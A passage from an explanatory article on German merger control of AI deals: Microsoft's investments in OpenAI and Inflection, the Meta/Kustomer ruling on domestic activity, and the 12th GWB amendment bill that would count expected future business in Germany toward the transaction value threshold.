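Inflection also needed substantial operations in Germany when the deal closed. The authority determined how many people there used Pi monthly and daily around that time, and checked the figures against Inflection's internal documents and communications. It considered the numbers too low and discontinued the case in November 2024. The press release does not give the figures, so it is unclear how many users would have been enough.

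OpenAI's business in Germany became substantial only after Microsoft had gained influence over the company. Inflection never had substantial business there because Microsoft hired its team before Pi had found many German users. The threshold is meant to catch early purchases, but the earlier a buyer acts, the less business its target is likely to have in Germany.

### Objections to treating hiring as a merger

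Microsoft had already argued before the CMA that the Inflection deal was not a merger. According to Noerr, Microsoft said that Inflection had not transferred any employees, because they had chosen to resign and sign individual contracts with Microsoft. It also said that it had acquired only "factors of production", which merger control did not cover. The CMA rejected both arguments.

Microsoft's agreements with Inflection and its shareholders weaken its argument about individual choice. In an ordinary recruitment campaign, the new employer doesn't need an agreement with the old employer's owners. The argument is stronger when a company only recruits from a competitor, because employees are free to change jobs and a rule that treated every successful recruitment campaign as a merger would restrict that freedom.

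Lawyers also point to the authority's earlier caution. In 2019, the managing director and 27 of the 45 employees of the booking agency Four Artists moved to a new Eventim subsidiary. According to Noerr, Mundt called this "annoying" but said that Eventim did not have to notify the authority that it was creating the subsidiary. The analysis of the Inflection case on LexBlog cites both this case and WAZ/Ostthüringer, a case from the authority's activity report for 1991/92.

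The Eventim case is hard to reconcile with the view that hiring a team can transfer a company's competitive potential. A booking agency depends on its employees' contacts with artists, so Eventim may have obtained much of what the authority had stopped it from buying. The Inflection case differed mainly in its additional agreements on technology and funding. LexBlog therefore thinks the authority may have changed its approach only for hiring that comes with such agreements.

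LexBlog also expects companies to be less certain about when they must notify a deal. A mistake could be particularly awkward in an acqui-hire. Courts and companies know how to deal with an invalid sale of shares, but it is much less clear what would happen to the employment contracts of researchers who had already changed jobs.

Noerr, by contrast, welcomes the authority's finding. The firm regards acqui-hires as an advanced form of killer acquisition, which large technology companies often use to avoid merger control. This is a good reason to judge a deal by what it achieves rather than by its legal form. But Microsoft had little reason to challenge the finding in court, since the authority closed the case without requiring anything of the company.

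### The European and British decisions

Germany's lower standard of influence made no difference in the Inflection case. The European Commission, whose rules require control, and the CMA also considered the deal a concentration. Germany and the EU could not review it because it did not meet their thresholds.

The CMA could review the Inflection deal because its powers cover a merger if the target has enough turnover in the UK, or if the companies together supply more than 25 per cent of a product or service there. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* treats ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products as part of Microsoft's activities, because Microsoft has been able to influence OpenAI since 2019. This presumably made it easier to reach the 25 per cent mark, even though few people used Pi. The German condition concerns only the target's own business, so Microsoft's strength in chatbots could not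 make up for Inflection's weakness.

The CMA cleared the Inflection deal in September 2024. According to Noerr, the CMA had no significant concerns about competition because so few people used Inflection's products. The German authority might well have cleared the deal for the same reason, so the gap in German law may not have changed the outcome.

The standard of influence mattered more in the OpenAI case, because the Commission would have needed to find control. British law also recognises material influence, but the CMA had much the same timing problem. It had not thought the 2019 investment worth investigating, because OpenAI was not selling products or services in the UK. By the time the partnership became important, it was too late to review that investment.

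By then, the CMA could examine only whether Microsoft had moved from material influence to control. German law may be more flexible, because a stronger link can count as a new concentration even if it falls short of control. The Bundeskartellamt might therefore be able to review an increase in Microsoft's influence over OpenAI that the CMA could not.

### The same steps for Google and Amazon

Google and Amazon have made similar deals with AI start-ups. The following analysis applies the reasoning from the two Microsoft cases to those deals and is not the authority's own view.

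The only AI deals the Bundeskartellamt names in its activity report for 2023 and 2024 are Microsoft's. Google and Amazon may also have filed notifications, since the report leaves unnamed most of the 36 deals the authority dealt with in those years that might have fallen under the transaction value threshold. The 36 included 24 notifications, some of which companies made only as a precaution.

#### The stakes in Anthropic

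Google and Amazon both own minority stakes in Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, and both supply it with computing power. To decide whether either stake gives material competitive influence, the authority would have to examine each investor's rights and how much Anthropic depends on that investor. In AI cases, the CMA considers commitments to buy computing power, distribution agreements and the prospect of further cooperation.

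Anthropic is in a different position from the one OpenAI was in when Microsoft was its only supplier of computing power. Google and Amazon compete with each other in cloud, so Anthropic may be able to turn to one if the other puts pressure on it. This makes influence harder to prove, but the two investors could still each influence different parts of Anthropic's business.

Timing would matter here too, because Anthropic did not launch the Claude chatbot in Europe until May 2024, after both companies had made their first investments. If they gained influence with those investments, they probably had no duty to notify, for the same reason as Microsoft in 2019 and 2021. If they gained or strengthened it through later investments, Anthropic's business in Germany could have been large enough to require notification. The authority might also count people who use Claude through another company's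 product toward that business.

#### The hires from Character.AI, Adept and Windsurf

In 2024 Google hired the founders and some of the researchers of Character.AI, a chatbot company, and obtained a licence to its technology. Amazon made a similar deal that year with Adept, which was developing AI agents for office work. In 2025 Google hired the chief executive and part of the research team of Windsurf, which makes a programming tool, and also took a licence.

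Amazon's deal with Adept looks most like Microsoft's deal with Inflection, since Amazon took on Adept's leadership and much of its team. But Adept did not have a widely used product, so the deal would probably have failed the test of substantial operations in Germany, even if the price had been high enough.

Character.AI had a popular chatbot, so it was more likely to have enough German users. It is less clear that Google took over its competitive position, because Character.AI kept most of its staff and continued to run the service. The authority could instead ask whether the agreements gave Google material competitive influence over the remaining company.

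Windsurf would be harder still to classify. Soon after Google's deal, another AI company, Cognition, bought the rest of the business, including the product and its customers, so Google can hardly have taken over Windsurf's market position. But Google may have acquired much of Windsurf's ability to develop new products, and the Inflection case does not settle whether that would be enough if almost the entire workforce did not move too.

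## Business in Germany: the condition that court and government are widening

Microsoft did not have to notify the Bundeskartellamt of either of its AI deals, because the start-ups did too little business in Germany to meet the condition for notification. The Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) has since made this condition easier to meet. The federal government now wants to also count business that a start-up will probably do in Germany in the future.

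### Meta and Kustomer

The court ruled on the transaction value threshold for the first time on 17 June 2025, in a case about Meta's purchase of Kustomer. According to the Bundesgerichtshof's *Meta/Kustomer* (2025), Kustomer sells cloud software that helps businesses deal with their customers by bringing together everything they know about each one, such as orders, returns and complaints. Only a small part of Kustomer's turnover came from Germany.

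Meta notified the Austrian authority of the deal in 2021, and the European Commission took over that case. In December 2021, the Bundeskartellamt formally decided that Meta had to file in Germany too, and Meta then filed under protest. The Commission cleared the deal with conditions in January 2022, and the Bundeskartellamt cleared it two weeks later. The companies had to pay a fee of 25,000 euros, which Meta challenged in court, arguing that it had never been required to file.

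The Higher Regional Court of Düsseldorf agreed with Meta. The court considered only Kustomer's business customers, because they alone decided whether to use the software, as Mondaq's *German court clarifies scope of substantial domestic operations* explains. It also found that Germany's share of Kustomer's worldwide turnover was too small. The Federal Court of Justice overturned this judgment.

#### Why access to data can count

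The Bundesgerichtshof accepted that a company is normally active where its customers are. But a company can also be active in Germany if a characteristic feature of its service links it to German markets and could affect competition there. Kustomer could not provide its service without processing data about its clients' customers. Once Meta owned Kustomer, access to the data of people in Germany could strengthen Meta's position in online advertising.

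It was enough that Kustomer could technically access the data. Meta argued that it might not be allowed to use the data, but the court left that question to the review of the deal itself. The data also did not have to be an important reason for the purchase.

The same reasoning could apply to an AI start-up that sells only to businesses. If a German insurer uses the start-up's model to answer customers' questions, the start-up may process data about millions of people in Germany even though it has only one client there. The argument would be much weaker if the insurer ran the model on its own servers, because the start-up would have no access to the data.

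The court expressly left open whether data about people in Germany also count if the business customer is abroad, for example a French online shop, because the authority had not based its decision on such cases. Clifford Chance's *German Federal Court of Justice Broadens "Substantial Operations in Germany" Test* (2025) nevertheless describes the ruling as covering them.

#### How little activity is enough

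The court held that only marginal activity in Germany falls outside the threshold. The activity must be able to noticeably influence German markets, but the court did not set a high standard for this. The size of the target's business abroad is irrelevant, because a given number of German users matters equally for competition in Germany however many users the company has elsewhere.

Turnover is generally not a suitable measure either. In Kustomer's case, the authority had counted the people in Germany whose data the company processed, and the court accepted this. The published ruling omits the number, so other companies cannot use it as a benchmark.

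The ruling also weakens the 17.5 million euro minimum that the authority's guidance sets for mature markets, where turnover is a fair measure of a company's potential. The court left open whether a market's maturity matters and said that, if it does, it could limit the threshold only in exceptional cases.

The authority had closed the Inflection case seven months earlier. It has not published how many German users Inflection's chatbot Pi had, but they might have been more than marginal under the court's standard.

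The court kept the condition narrow on one point, requiring that the target already be active in Germany when the companies notify the deal. The court considered what Meta might later do with Kustomer's existing data, but business that a target may start in future does not count.

### What the government wants to change

In the bill for the 12th amendment, Germany's federal government proposes to include future business in the condition. It argues that a digital product can disrupt German markets before it launches in Germany, and that the Bundeskartellamt could not examine Microsoft's deals with OpenAI and Inflection because the relevant business in Germany was still to come. It adds that no authority in the world can review some deals of this kind.

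The bill would also raise the turnover thresholds and simplify their structure. All deals would have to meet the first two conditions in the table, and either the third condition or both of the last two.

| Condition | Present law | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Combined worldwide turnover | More than 500 million euros | More than 750 million euros |
| One company's turnover in Germany | More than 50 million euros | More than 75 million euros |
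| Another company's turnover in Germany | More than 17.5 million euros | More than 20 million euros |
| Value of the consideration | More than 400 million euros | More than 400 million euros |
| Target's business in Germany | Substantial now | Substantial now or expected to become so |

The bill would give the transaction value threshold the same status as the ordinary turnover test. The government also wants to make clear that the threshold can cover mature markets, because innovative rivals can appear there too.

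#### How to forecast a company's business

The forecast should normally cover no more than two years. It can be longer if there are clear reasons, such as slow innovation in the industry, but should not exceed three to five years. A merely conceivable launch in Germany is not enough.

The government suggests looking at how similar products have done. Its typical case is digital technology that a company develops abroad for users worldwide. Research abroad can also count if its results will foreseeably affect German markets, though the effect is harder to predict the further the research is from a finished product. The authority is to explain the criteria in new guidance by the end of July 2027. The law would take effect the day after its publication, so companies might have to make forecasts for some months without the guidance.

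The government also expects the wider threshold to allow more referrals to the European Commission, of the kind that failed in the Inflection case.

#### The short notice

Companies whose deals are covered by the transaction value threshold could first submit a short notice instead of a full notification. The notice would describe the companies, their turnover, any activities in which they compete or supply each other, and the reasons for the deal, but would not have to include market shares. The companies could close the deal if the authority did not ask for a full notification within two weeks.

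The authority should ask for a full filing unless the deal obviously does not need a main examination. It would not have to give reasons, and the companies could not challenge the request in court. A hyperscaler buying a leading AI developer would probably have to file in full anyway, so it might save time by skipping the notice.

#### How many more deals

The German government expects the wider threshold to add about two cases a year, for a yearly total of 32 that only this threshold covers. It thinks a short notice will be enough in 30 of them. The higher turnover thresholds should remove about 120 of the roughly 875 notifications that companies now submit each year.

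The figure of 32 looks high, since the authority counted only 36 possible cases for 2023 and 2024 together in its activity report. The increase of two may be too low, because some companies already file as a precaution and more may do so if they have to predict a target's future business.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a cloud company has worldwide turnover of 200 billion euros, including 5 billion in Germany. It wants to buy an American start-up with an AI assistant for 600 million euros. The start-up has only 2,000 test users in Germany and no turnover there, but it plans to launch a German-language version of the assistant in nine months.

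The assistant is already available in Britain, where 2 per cent of the population used it every month within a year of its launch. If it did equally well among Germany's roughly 83 million people, it would have:

83 million × 0.02 = 1.66 million monthly users

The buyer alone meets the turnover conditions under both the present law and the bill, and the price is above 400 million euros. Under present law, the deal is probably not subject to review, because 2,000 test users are likely to count as marginal activity. Under the bill, the companies would probably have to file, because they could expect 1.66 million users within 21 months. Under the authority's current guidance, a communications app with a million German users counts as substantially active.

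The result would change if the start-up had no plans for Germany and no record in similar countries, because there would be little basis for a forecast. The deal would not be subject to review at a price of 390 million euros, however many users the companies expected.

The bill would also exempt some deals from review. If the same buyer paid 300 million euros for a start-up with 19 million euros of German turnover, it would have to file today because that turnover exceeds 17.5 million. It would not have to file under the bill, because the turnover is below 20 million and the price is below 400 million.

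### OpenAI and Inflection under the new rule

The government uses both Microsoft cases to justify the bill but does not show that the new rule would have covered them. The following analysis tries to determine whether it would have, and is not the view of the government or the authority. The bill does not provide for reopening deals already closed.

#### A forecast for OpenAI

A two-year forecast made when Microsoft first invested in July 2019 would have ended in July 2021, so even a perfect one would have missed OpenAI's business in Germany, which became substantial in 2023. A five-year forecast would have covered ChatGPT, but there was little evidence in 2019 to support one because OpenAI was mainly a research laboratory.

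The second investment, in March 2021, is a better candidate for meeting this condition. Two years later, ChatGPT had been available for four months. In 2021 nobody could have predicted its success, but OpenAI had already begun to offer its language model GPT-3 to software developers, and it would have been reasonable to expect some of them to use it in Germany. Under the court's standard, this business would only have needed to be more than marginal.

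The bill does not remove another obstacle. The authority left open whether Microsoft already had its influence over OpenAI in 2019. If so, the second investment would have been reviewable only if it strengthened the link between the companies, as with the third in 2023.

The new rule would thus have given the authority a reasonable argument for reviewing the 2021 investment, but only a weak one for 2019.

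#### A forecast for a company that has lost its staff

The Inflection case is harder because the deal itself changed the company's future. Once almost all the employees had moved to Microsoft, there was little reason to expect that Pi would find many new users in Germany. If the authority had to base its forecast on what remained of Inflection, the new rule would not have helped. Under that approach, a buyer could make review less likely by hiring more of the staff.

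It would make more sense to ask how Inflection would have developed without the deal. The threshold is meant to catch killer acquisitions, so a buyer should not escape review by planning to close its target. Inflection had its own model and a public chatbot, Pi, so it might have gained a substantial number of German users within two years. But Microsoft could have replied that Pi had been available since May 2023 and still had few users in Germany.

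The authority could also look at what Microsoft was likely to do with the team and the technology. It had found that Microsoft in effect took over Inflection's business, and Microsoft sells AI products in Germany. The Bundesregierung gives this approach some support by listing likely post-merger supplies among the signs of future business in Germany. But the bill itself refers to the future activity of the company being acquired, so Microsoft would argue that its own sales do not count.

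The bill does not specify which approach is right. Unless the authority explains this in its new guidance, companies planning an acqui-hire may not know whether they have to file.

### What the authority wanted instead

The economics ministry published its first draft on 4 June 2026. According to Heuking's summary of the Bundeskartellamt's statement, the authority welcomed the plan to widen the threshold but asked for changes. The draft made the short notice compulsory, and the authority wanted it to be optional. It also wanted to replace the condition of domestic activity with one of domestic effects, under which the deal would have to affect competition in Germany.

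A test of effects would suit acqui-hires better. The authority could ask whether competition in Germany would suffer if Microsoft obtained Inflection's team and technology. It would not need to decide what Inflection would have done in Germany, or whether Inflection still existed in any meaningful sense. But companies would have to assess a deal's effects on competition just to find out whether they must file.

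The authority also criticised the higher German turnover thresholds. According to SZA's *Mandanteninformation Kartellrecht* (2026), it warned that they could create a gap in protection and limit its ability to stop companies from gaining economic power.

The government approved its bill in July and on 14 August sent it to the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states. CMS's *12th Amendment to the German Act against Restraints of Competition* finds the main merger proposals essentially unchanged from the June draft. The government accepted only one of the authority's three requests.

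| Subject | June draft | The authority's request | August bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short notice | Compulsory | Optional | Optional |
| Link to Germany | Current or expected activity | Effects on competition | Current or expected activity |
| German turnover thresholds | 75 and 20 million euros | No such increase | 75 and 20 million euros |

The government did not fully revise its explanatory notes, and one passage still calls the short notice compulsory. The notes also explain expected activity in terms of effects on German markets, so the authority may get part of what it wanted when it applies the law.

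In 2022, the Monopolies Commission, which advises the government on competition, had proposed abolishing the condition of domestic activity, or at least including expected activity. The government chose the more cautious option. Under the Commission's first proposal, Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI would have met the threshold on price alone, as long as the deal had effects in Germany.

### Objections from lawyers, industry and start-ups

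Most critics object that the forecast is too vague. Germany's Federal Bar, BRAK (2026), argues that courts would struggle to apply criteria such as a company's closeness to the German market, and that a forecast of up to five years makes this worse. In *12. Amendment to the German Act Against Restraints of Competition (GWB)*, the Federation of German Industries (BDI) also expects new uncertainty and considers the increase in the turnover thresholds too small.

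These objections are serious, because a company that wrongly decides not to file risks invalid contracts. But a buyer that pays more than 400 million euros for a start-up has usually estimated the start-up's future sales, including those in Germany. It can use these estimates for the forecast, although they may be less reliable for a technology still at the research stage.

The digital industry association Bitkom takes a middle position. In its entry in the Lobbyregister (2026), the official lobbying register, it asks for a clearer rule but warns against gaps in merger control for digital markets. The law firm A&O Shearman had already told its clients in June, in *German Merger Control Amendments* (2026), that the reform would cover more AI partnerships.

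Several associations also feared that the short notice would cause delay. The insurers' association GDV asked in its *Stellungnahme des Gesamtverbandes der Deutschen Versicherungswirtschaft zum Referentenentwurf einer 12. Novelle* for the option to submit a full notification immediately, which the August bill allows. The BDI still thinks the short notice could lengthen proceedings, which would happen if the authority asked for a full notification after the two weeks.

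Start-up founders and investors have a different concern. They often hope to sell to a large company, and stricter merger control could make such buyers more hesitant or lower the price they will pay. The government replies that German start-ups sold for more than 400 million euros have usually been subject to merger control since 2017, and that it knows of no case in which this prevented a sale. It neither intends nor expects the new rule to prevent sales.

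This is only partly reassuring, because the government might not hear of an offer that a buyer never made. Its stronger point is that the new rule mainly affects companies not yet active in Germany, whereas most German start-ups already are.

### Where the bill stands

The government declared the bill particularly urgent because of its fuel price provisions, and the Bundesrat had until 25 September 2026 to comment. In early October the Greens introduced their own motion on the reform, according to the Bundestag's *Grüne verlangen verbraucherfreundliches Kartellrecht* (2026).

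Experts then disagreed about the bill at a hearing in the Bundestag's economic committee, Jeglinski (2026) reported on 14 October in *Unterschiedliche Auffassungen zur Kartellrechtsnovelle*. At the hearing, the Bundeskartellamt welcomed another part of the bill, which would let it search data on public contracts for signs of collusion between bidders. The Bundestag does not appear to have held a final vote since.
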